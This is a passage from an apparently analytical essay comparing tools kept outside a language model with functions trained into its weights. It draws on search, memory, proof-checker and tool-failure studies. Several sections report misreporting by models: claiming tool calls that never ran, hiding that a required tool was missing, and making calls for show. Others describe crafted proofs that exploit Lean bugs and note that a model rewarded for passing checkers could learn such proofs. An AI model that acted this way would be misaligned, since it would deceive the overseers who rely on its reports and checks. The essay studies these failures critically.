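Three of the four models improved without further training, and the larger Qwen model gained almost 18 points. Practice on search results they wrote themselves had taught these models a way of searching that also works with a real engine. The larger Llama model, which had the best recall, got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the text it had written for itself in training.

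A compromise is to search only when the model seems unsure. Fan and colleagues always used a real search for the first query, then used one for later queries only when the model's uncertainty rose as it wrote the query. This cut searches by 20% to 42%. Accuracy changed little for three of the models, but the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.4%.

### One right answer in 1,024 attempts

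Fan and colleagues also report that, before any of this training, the 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 87.2% of Bamboogle questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), compared with about 35% on a single attempt.

It would be a mistake to read the 87.2% as the share of answers that the model knows. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

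$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.002$ and $k = 1{,}024$, this comes to 87%. A model could therefore reach that score while giving a wrong answer 499 times out of 500. On some questions, random guessing could do the same. For example, if the answer is one of 500 plausible years, a model that picks a year at random each time has an 87% chance of being right at least once.

In practice, somebody has to pick the right answer out of the 1,024 without already knowing it. Fan and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer improved accuracy only marginally, even with many attempts. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer will be chosen.

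Repeated sampling also nearly erased the difference between a small and a large model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights reached 81.2% and 81.4% with 1,024 attempts. The smaller model may store nearly as much as the larger one but produce it less reliably, or 1,024 guesses may cover most of the plausible answers to each question. The scores fit both explanations. Either way, the guesses are useful only if the model can check them, and a search engine is a good way to do that.

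### Moving an outside memory into weights

An agent can also store its own experience and search it. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a preregistered study, tested whether training could move the benefit of such a store into a model's weights. The agent was a model with 31 billion weights that had to move a simulated robot arm to within 5 centimeters of a cube. After each attempt, the model wrote down a lesson. At the start of a new attempt, software retrieved the lessons and camera images from the most similar past situations.

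The agent succeeded in 49.3% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it. Tu then trained students on the successful and unsuccessful moves the agent made with memory. The students started from the same model, and training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

| Model | Without memory (%) | With memory attached (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, no adapter | 22 | 48 |
| Student trained on actions | 25 | 53 |
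| Student trained on reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Student trained on lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Student trained on lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

The students did about as well without the memory as an agent that never had one. All of them had the full advantage again when they could use the memory, and so did the original model with no training. The gap between 26% and 49% was the study's main confirmed result.

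The evidence on whether the lessons helped in training is weaker. The student trained on lessons, reasoning and actions beat the one trained on actions alone by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −11 to +13. The study had about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 10-point gain it was designed to look for. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that the lessons had gone into the weights, but did not claim to have refuted it.

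According to Tu, the students learned the average correction but not when to apply it. On their first move, they all aimed 7 or 8 centimeters to one side of the arm's starting position. With the memory attached, the shift averaged about 3 centimeters, varied more, and tracked the correction needed for the cube's position. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits the scores well.

The adapter probably had enough room to store the memory's 547 short lessons. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per weight in an adapter of the same type, and an adapter for a model this large probably has tens of millions of weights. Tu points out that the adapter may still have been too limited to work out the right correction for each situation. Another possibility is that the 992 successful moves in the training data were too few. Zhou and colleagues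 did get a model to absorb much of its spatial tools' help, using about 42,000 rewritten rollouts.

These results come from one distillation method in one simulated task. In a harder task with two arms, attaching the memory raised success only from 14% to 20%, which could be chance. The study is good evidence that imitating an agent with a memory doesn't automatically transfer the memory's benefits, but other training methods might do better.

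### Searching from memory

Models can answer many search questions without searching. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks. DeepSeek's model gave exactly the expected answer to 36.7% of them, and Qwen3-32B to 18.6%. The paper takes the higher score as a sign that DeepSeek's training data overlapped with the benchmarks. That may be so, but a model with broad knowledge would also do well on questions about people and places in Wikipedia.

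Stored knowledge also guides the choice of queries. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from a document it had found. The agents often guessed an answer and then searched for confirmation. This can be efficient, since a good guess narrows the search, but it makes a model with more stored facts look like a better searcher.

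The study then removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. On average, six models solved 26.1% of the questions within four attempts without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. The misleading documents seem to have drawn them away from answers they could have given from memory. Some of the drop could also be sensible caution, because an agent that finds no support for its guess has a reason to doubt it.

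Guessing from memory fails when the answer is new. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp questions, although both sets took people about the same effort. Search is information-bound here, so a larger model would not help. Developers could later train the new facts into the weights, but they would have to keep doing so, and somebody would have to find the facts first.

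### A source that a reader can open

A model can memorize a document's title, or even its web address, but a reader who wants to check a claim needs the document itself. In Li's questions about researchers, the model had to name a real paper, system, affiliation or co-author, and the grader compared the reply with an outside record because a plausible title is easy to invent. In SSRL, the model writes its own search results. These look like documents and often contain the right answer, but there is no source document for a reader to open.

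Real search results solve this only if the model uses them. In *LiveBrowseComp*, when a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. A correct answer from such a model could still have come from memory, even if it cites a document that supports it.

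## What can people check in a separate tool that they cannot check in weights?

People can see what went into a separate tool and what came out, test the tool with no model attached, and correct it without retraining anything. If the function is in a model's weights, they can test the model's answers and, with much more effort, study parts of the mechanism. But checking a separate tool covers only the tool's own work. The model can still ignore the tool's result or report a result for a call that never ran.

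### One database query

Suppose a customer asks a manufacturer's support agent how long a pump's warranty lasts. The agent is a language model with access to the product database. It requests the pump's warranty entry, the database returns 24 months, and the agent tells the customer.

The software that runs the query can log the request and the reply, but an answer from memory leaves no such record. If the agent had told the customer 36 months, an engineer could use the log to determine whether the database held a wrong figure, the agent looked up the wrong pump, or the agent misreported the right entry.

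The engineer can also test the database alone by comparing every entry with the company's warranty documents. If the company keeps dated copies, someone can repeat a query months later on the data as it stood on the day of the original query. When the warranty changes to 36 months, a clerk edits one entry and every later query returns the new figure. The company can delete the entry or cut off the agent's access to the database.

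Correcting or removing a database entry does not change the model, though. The agent may have the figure of 24 months in its weights, or earlier in the conversation, and answer without querying the database. Search agents often guess an answer first and then look for confirmation. So the clerk's correction reaches the customer only if the agent queries the database and uses the reply.

### The same warranty held in weights

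Suppose the company had trained its warranty terms into the model. Testers could ask about each product in several wordings. If the model answers $n$ randomly chosen questions correctly in a row, its error rate $p$ on such questions is probably below $3/n$, because at $p = 3/n$ the chance of a perfect run, $(1-p)^n$, is only about 5%. So 3,000 correct answers in a row would support an error rate below 0.1%.

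That figure applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions. For example, a test with only numbers and lists would have missed the trouble Rahmani's code-predicting model had with text strings.

Testers can also try to get the model to report honestly what it believes. In November 2025, Anthropic tested techniques for this in settings where models state things they believe to be false. The best were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. These techniques aim to make a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, so even if they fully succeeded, a model with last year's warranty in its weights would still give the customer the wrong answer.

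Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can examine the mechanism itself, as the experiments on arithmetic did. But those results are incomplete and cover only particular computations on short numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix reproduced about 86% of the effect of GPT-J's real internal state on addition, which is a lot for a scientific explanation but not enough to certify a calculator.

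Developers can also edit a fact by changing the weights, with ordinary fine-tuning or with methods that alter only a few of them, but related answers then have to change too. If a customer asks whether a pump bought 30 months ago is still covered, an edited model might use the old warranty term, even though it gives the new one when asked directly. With the database, both answers depend on the same entry. Edits can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Houliston and colleagues trained new facts into finished models, the models got worse at an unrelated language test. It is harder to confirm that a fact has been removed than that it has been corrected, because a model that has stopped giving the old term may still contain it.

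### Why a proof checker has to stay separate

The case for keeping the tool separate is clearest in mathematics. In a formal proof, every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). There are so many steps that software does the checking. The most popular program among mathematicians is Lean, in which a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proof.

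People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude's help. It is even longer, at roughly 17 million lines, and no person can read that much code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later.

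That confidence doesn't depend on how reliable Claude is, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule, even if Claude guesses and fails thousands of times.

Checking a proof is computation-bound, since the proof and the rules determine the verdict, so a model could learn to predict the kernel's verdict quite well. Such predictions would be useful for deciding which drafts to work on, but they could not replace the kernel. Suppose a predictor judges 99.9% of proofs correctly, and a model produces 10,000 wrong proofs for every right one. The predictor would accept about ten wrong proofs along with the right one, so a proof it accepted would have only about a 9% chance of being right. Rewarding the model for the predictor's approval would make this worse, because training would favor errors that the predictor misses.

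Even a predictor that never made a mistake wouldn't solve this, because people would have to run the kernel to know it was always right.

### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, lists four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

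A wrong statement can look right. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about what Lean's kernel had checked.

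Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in a definition would usually make the theorem false.

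A correct formal proof can also differ from the written proof it comes with. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that the kernel never checked.

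Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports how physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. They checked that the formal statement matched the problem and left Lean to check about a million lines of proof. This was a sensible way to divide the work. The physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

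### When the checker is wrong

Lean itself has had serious faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in how it handled certain nested definitions. According to the post-mortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

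Release notes from Lean (2026) add that nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug. A second checker can therefore catch a false proof that the first one accepts, but Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers protect well against accidents but less well against a proof built to fool both, which a model could learn to write if it is rewarded for passing them.

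A few weeks later the security company Trail of Bits found another fault, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that used both versions could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from such a contradiction.

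This time the fake proof relied on Lean's compiler, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the assumptions behind the proof included an extra entry for the compiler, which would have warned a reader who checked it. The company could also name the affected versions, all stable releases up to 4.33.1, and the developers had fixed the whole problem within five days.

These episodes are reasons not to trust Lean blindly, but they are also a good reason to keep the checker separate. Lean's code is public, and people working with AI models found both faults. The developers fixed each one in a numbered version, and anyone can recheck old proofs with it. If the checker had been a model and had accepted the Collatz proof, its developers could have trained it to reject that trick, but they would then have had to find out which of its other verdicts had changed.

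Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the Riemann proof does well on all four of Buzzard's questions. Its statement uses a one-line definition already in Lean's public library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched the original byte for byte. A separate comparison tool confirmed that the code proves that statement, and every kernel accepted the proof with only Lean's three standard assumptions.

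### Calls that made little difference

A mathematician can refuse to believe a proof until the kernel accepts it. But with most tools, the model itself decides how to use the result, and it may ignore it. Guo and colleagues blanked out the results of DeepEyesV2's image tools and found that this rarely changed whether the model's answers about real-world images were right.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* reports a similar test of six models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. Each time a model asked for a crop, the researchers returned a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table gives accuracy for five of the models on V*, the test of small details in large images.

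| Model | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |

For DeepEyes and Thyme, the content of the crops made almost no difference. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL clearly used the content of theirs. Their reasoning often included remarks that a crop didn't match the request, and they kept requesting crops until they ran out of calls. Many of these runs ended without an answer, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy. But when the researchers made the models answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below normal.

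They also measured the effect of single calls. Before and after each one, they took the probability the model gave to the right option and subtracted that of the most probable wrong option. For DeepEyes, this lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so the content of the crop accounted for only about 0.05. Something about making the call seems to account for the rest. The reading before the call may also be too low, because it forces an answer when the model was about to do something else.

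For Qwen3-VL, the lead grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one. But 64% of its calls came when the lead was already above 0.95 and a crop could add almost nothing. A model can therefore depend heavily on some of its calls and make many others for no benefit, and the two kinds of call look the same in a log.

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One copy received the real crops that the tool returned, while the other received a short note in place of each crop that the image had been skipped. The copy trained and tested with the note averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, against 69.8% for the copy that received real crops. The researchers conclude that the useful part of a call is the text the model writes before the image arrives, which sets out where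 to look and what to look for.

Their scores support a narrower conclusion, because the original model, answering directly with no tools and no extra training, averages 73.9% on the same six benchmarks, higher than either copy. The crops weren't helping on these questions, so it isn't surprising that a placeholder did just as well. A fair test of whether the returned images matter needs questions where the tool raises accuracy. Shao and colleagues do limit their claim to current training data and benchmarks, and say that other tasks may need the images.

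Another of their experiments supports the idea more directly. They gave a second model 1,000 questions from the training data. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with only the text that came before the first result, including the code for the crop. But the model that wrote this text had seen the original image, so its description of where to look may give away part of the answer.

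During the reinforcement learning that followed, the copy that received real images stopped calling the tool by step 300, while the copy that received only the note settled at a call rate of about 75%. Someone who counted calls would have picked the second copy as the one that relied on looking closely at images, even though it had never received a crop.

### Calls that never ran

A model can also describe a tool call that didn't take place. In 2025 the research organization Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise claimed to have used a calculator for a cosine when it hadn't.

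Training with tools can make this more common, as Yin and colleagues found with unanswerable questions. More recent commercial models still give results for calls that never ran, though *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that the surrounding software contributed to nearly all the failed runs it examined.

A model that has absorbed a tool normally writes the tool's output itself, even when it is working as intended. The policy that Cui and colleagues trained still wrote tool requests and outputs after the tools had stopped running, and a reader can't tell from such a transcript whether the chart tool or the model produced a table.

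### When a call record is evidence

A record of a tool call supports an answer only if the call happened, the tool worked correctly, the output influenced the answer, and someone else can reproduce the result.

A record can show that the call happened only if it comes from the software that ran the tool and the model can't write to it. To judge whether the tool was sound, you need tests of the version that ran, and you need to know what it was asked to do. The faulty versions of Lean were sound for nearly every proof, but not for a proof written to exploit the fault.

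Finding out whether the tool's output shaped the answer takes an experiment. In the warranty example, an engineer could rerun the conversation with the database's reply changed from 24 months to 30. If the agent still gives 24, the figure came from somewhere else. That may be harmless today because 24 is correct, but the agent would probably keep answering 24 after a real correction too. The altered reply has to be plausible, because an obviously wrong one may make the model behave quite differently, as the random crops did with Mini-o3.

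To reproduce a tool's result, someone needs the saved inputs, the same version of the tool and sometimes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, which he managed on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reproducing a web search also requires saved copies of the pages, since they may change or disappear.

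A record can meet all of these conditions and still reveal little about why the model made the call. In the Countdown rollout, anyone can confirm that (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) is 44, but no one can tell from the calculator's log why the policy chose that expression, or why it called the calculator after working out the answer in text. The model's stated reasons may not help either. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* classed some runs as making calls without using the results. In those runs, the model had already settled on the final answer in its reasoning before the call about 58% of the time, compared with 28% in runs that used the tool well.

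When a model fails to make a tool call it should have made, the missed call leaves no record. Zeng and colleagues tested models repeatedly without tools and found many missed calls on problems that the models usually got wrong. The model's weights determine when it calls a tool, so people can study that decision only with methods that work on weights.

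## When is it worth keeping a function outside the model?

A function is worth keeping outside the model if calling it adds more value than the call costs. A call can make a right answer more likely, and it can leave a record that someone can check. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer compared with a wrong one, $\Delta$ the accuracy the call adds, $R$ the value of the record, and $c$ the cost of the call, including tokens and delay. A builder can take each function in turn and have the model call the tool if

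$$V\Delta + R > c$$

Suppose a right answer is worth $0.10 and a call costs $0.002 (both numbers are invented). If the call raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, it adds $0.003 of value on average and is worth making. If it raises accuracy by only 1 point, it adds $0.001 and isn't worth making unless the record of the call is worth more than another $0.001.

The rule can exclude a tool before anyone builds it. A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most 2 points, worth $0.002, so at these prices a tool could at best break even on accuracy alone. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's need for a tool (it fails without one) from the tool's utility (the change the tool makes to the model's score). Need limits utility but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can fail with the tool too.

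### What the training reward leaves out

An outcome-only reward pays for accuracy and pays nothing for the record. Training can therefore remove calls that an auditor would want.

With the same invented numbers, if a right answer earns a reward of 1, the call costs 0.02. Suppose the call adds 1 point of accuracy, worth 0.01 in reward, and its record is worth $0.0015, or 0.015 in reward. The call is worth making, since its total value of 0.025 is more than its cost. But a reward with a call price of 0.02 leaves out the record's value. The accuracy gain alone is less than the call price, so in the idealized dynamics the model eventually stops calling the tool.

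Rewarding the model with 0.015 for each call is a risky fix because the model could make the call and ignore the result. When Ma and colleagues gave a bonus for right answers that included a crop, harmful calls increased along with helpful ones. If a company needs the record, its software should make the call every time and compare the result with the model's answer.

### How much accuracy a call adds

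Wu and colleagues tested seven models on two tools, a calculator and a search engine. They ran each model once without the tool and once with a forced call to it. The table shows two of the models, and its last column applies the invented $0.10 to the measured gain for GPT-5.5.

| Task | Tool | GPT-OSS-120B, without → with (%) | GPT-5.5, without → with (%) | Value of a call for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
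| Products of 2 to 7 short numbers | calculator | 90 → 100 | 99 → 100 | $0.001 |
| Squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits | calculator | 11 → 100 | 81 → 100 | $0.019 |
| Word problems with large numbers | calculator | 66 → 64 | 72 → 75 | $0.003 |
| Short factual questions | search | 38 → 76 | 65 → 57 | −$0.008 |

The same search tool doubled one model's score and lowered GPT-5.5's, so a builder has to measure the tool's effect on the model in use and measure again when the model changes. GPT-5.5's loss may not carry over to a better search setup, since this tool returned only titles, snippets and addresses for up to five pages, and the researchers capped each answer at 512 tokens.

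A calculator can even make a model less accurate if the model uses it badly. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, got 17% of the multiplication problems right without the calculator and none right with it.

The models often made poor choices about when to use a tool. GPT-5.5 called the calculator on 66% of the multiplication problems, though doing so could raise its score by at most 1 point. It searched on 49% of the factual questions and scored 66%. With perfect choices in hindsight, it would have searched on 11% and scored 76%. Some of that 10-point difference is luck, because the 76% counts the better of two attempts at each question, and results vary randomly between attempts.

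Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state, whether it needs a tool. On questions about people, places and products, with calls allowed on 40% of them, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 when the classifier chose when to call the tool and 0.74 when the model chose. Predicting utility worked less well, since it also depends on what the tool will return. On the word problems, the classifier lowered a Mistral model's score from 0.51 to 0.43 because it made the model call a calculator more often, and the model used the calculator badly.

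### Delay, fees and retraining

A simple tool takes almost no time to run. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, measured 0.07 milliseconds for a calculator and 25 to 40 milliseconds to set up an isolated environment for code. The surrounding software can take much longer. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,000 tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and measured the time each spent outside the tool itself. The median was 0.13 seconds and the average 1.11 seconds, but one call in a hundred spent 10 seconds or more, perhaps while waiting for someone to approve a command.

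*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that running tools took 13% to 48% of total task time. Absorption could in principle save some of this time, as it did for the vision model that answered 3.6 times as fast without its tools. But the coding agents in *AgentCgroup* (2026) spent the largest share of their shell-command time running tests. A model that absorbed this function would only be predicting the test results, so the tests would still need to be run.

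Builders can also reduce delay while keeping the function outside the model. In a production system that handles alarms, *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) had the model call ready-made tools instead of writing new code each time. The median delay fell by 42%, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 98.2%.

Tool fees vary. Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed web search at $10 per 1,000 searches in late November 2026, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which adds $0.01 with Claude Opus 5.5, so a search and one page cost about $0.02. Offering a tool adds at least 286 tokens to a request, or about $0.001 with the same model, even if the model doesn't use it, although reusing a stored prompt greatly reduces this cost.

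A calculator running on the builder's own machine has no fee and can save money. A short call to it fits in 100 output tokens, which cost $0.002 with Opus 5.5. If the model instead multiplied two 20-digit numbers by writing out the steps, it might use 8,000 tokens, which would cost $0.16.

Training a function into the weights also costs money. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $100 an hour to fine-tune o4-mini, though it was closing its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepted new users. If the model could absorb a function in an hour and each avoided call saved $0.002, the training would pay for itself after 50,000 avoided calls, not counting the cost of testing. That can be worthwhile for arithmetic, which never changes. If the function changes every week, the builder has to pay for training every week, and $100 would buy 40,000 searches of a company's own files at OpenAI's rate.

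### When the tool fails

Unlike a function in the weights, which works whenever the model works, a separate tool can fail while the model keeps running. The model may then give a wrong answer without warning.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs designed to include a tool fault. Depending on the model, the agents recovered and gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, and gave a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access, 78% of runs ended with the agent reporting failure or giving no result, and 15% ended with a confident wrong answer. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended with a confident wrong answer. In one case, an agent received a file with half its rows missing and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

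Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, though this agent had correctly added up the rows it received. Their remedy was a monitor that checks the values in an answer against the tool outputs and recalculates totals, with a stronger model supervising each step after an error. Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But if a tool returns only half the rows, recalculating the total gives the same wrong answer. This fault would be easy to catch if the tool reported how many rows it should have returned.

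A larger model does not necessarily handle tool faults better. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected faults modeled on reports from public tool projects. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion weights kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. People mostly report faults that persist, so these conditions are closer to a stress test than to ordinary use.

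For some functions, a model can fall back on its own knowledge, as the larger model did with a unit-conversion task in one of those runs. But *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that abandoned a correct answer from memory because a search returned nothing.

Working around a missing tool without saying so is worse when the source of the answer matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the tool for reading applications from a financial-aid task. Two models used other tools and reported their conclusions as if the information had come from the required source. For each function, the builder should decide in advance whether the model may answer without the tool and, if so, how it must disclose that.

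### When the tool is wrong, or the model misreads it

A separate tool also exposes the model to errors and attacks. A search engine, unlike a calculator, returns text that strangers wrote, which may contain false claims or instructions aimed at the model. A model that uses a function in its weights instead doesn't read that text when it answers, though someone may have planted false text in its training data.

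A wrong tool output doesn't usually make a model abandon a correct answer. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls by a vision model in which the tool was wrong and the model's answer before the call was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. The figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the calls.

The paper that introduced a method called CASE studied how this happens by giving three open models a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search, and measuring the probability of the correct option on multiple-choice questions before and after each call. For Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion weights, the probability rose by 17.2 points on average. But when it was already at least 80% before a call, it fell by 15.5 points on average, and in 16.3% of these cases it fell below 50%.

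Some of this fall is unavoidable because a probability near 100% has little room to rise. When the researchers shuffled the changes among questions of similar difficulty, 10.3% of the cases still dropped below one half. So about 6 of the 16 points of harm are specific to strong correct beliefs.

A tool can lead the model to a wrong answer even when the tool's output is correct. On one question, the right option combined two correct forms of the answer, and the model at first gave that option a probability above 99.99%. After Python confirmed that both forms equal 98,770, the model chose the option that contained only the number.

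They explain the harm with a model of averaging. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the model gives to the tool:

$$L_{\text{after}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{tool}}$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the tool's evidence supports it at 60%, and the two have equal weight, the result is 79%. Under this formula, a model that already favors the right answer more strongly than the tool does should give the tool no weight. That conclusion depends on averaging, which treats the tool's result as a replacement for the model's own estimate. If the tool's result were independent evidence, the odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 would multiply to 13.5 to 1, or 93%, and using the tool would help.

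One experiment tested whether the label on a false clue affects how often Qwen3-Coder abandons a right answer. Each clue was a short version of tool output that had previously misled the model. The model abandoned its right answer in 77.0% of cases when the clue was labeled as coming from "an external tool", 63.7% when it was labeled as reference information, and 78.6% when it was labeled as something the model's earlier reasoning might have overlooked. With a warning that tools can be wrong, the 77.0% fell to 37.4%. When the same labels were used without a false clue, the model changed its answer in at most 9.8% of cases.

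The way a clue is presented clearly affects whether a model accepts it, but the tool label isn't generally more persuasive than other labels. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion weights, accepted the clue in 20.5% of cases when it was presented as coming from a tool, 41.9% when it was presented as reference information and 85.0% when it was presented as something the model had overlooked. All the clues were false, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would make a model reject correct results.

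CASE decides between an answer reached with the tool and one reached without it. In its smallest form, it makes one attempt of each kind and gives each a certainty score,

$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the final probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose there are four options. The tool-free attempt gives B 97% and each of the others 1%, while the attempt with the tool gives C 55% and B 45%. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.50, so CASE answers B. With a larger budget, it makes further attempts when the two sides disagree or the vote is close.

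| Model | Random choice between the attempts (%) | CASE (%) | How often CASE is right when the attempts disagree and one is right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | 53.6 | 57.3 | 67 |
| Nvidia Nemotron, 30 billion weights | 66.0 | 68.5 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 44.0 | 46.0 | 59 |

A coin toss would score 50% in the last column, so certainty is a useful but weak signal. Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat, because it scores midway between always using the tool and never using it, and part of the gain might come from always using the better of the two. CASE calls the tool on every question and adds a tool-free attempt, so it can improve accuracy but doesn't save money.

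Models also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct tool results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems with code. This mistake caused at least 15% of the errors for every model and test they examined. Their remedy measures how confidently the model wrote the code, then prompts it to accept the result if confidence is high and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 points. A blanket instruction to trust or distrust tools would therefore make one of the two mistakes more common.

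The accuracy gain in the decision rule has to be what remains after subtracting these harms. If a tool corrects 5% of answers and turns another 3% from right to wrong, the gain is 2 percentage points, which is just enough for a call to break even at the invented prices.

### Mixed designs

A builder can also let the model answer from its weights and check a random sample with the tool. With 10,000 answers a day and tool calls at $0.002 each, checking 5% costs $1 a day, compared with $20 for checking everything. If 1% of answers are wrong, the 500 checks should find about 5 errors. If the rate rises to 3%, they should find about 15, enough to notice the change within a day or two. The other 9,500 answers have no record from the tool, and their errors go uncorrected. The software should pick the sample after the model has answered, so that the model can't take more care with the answers that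 will be checked.

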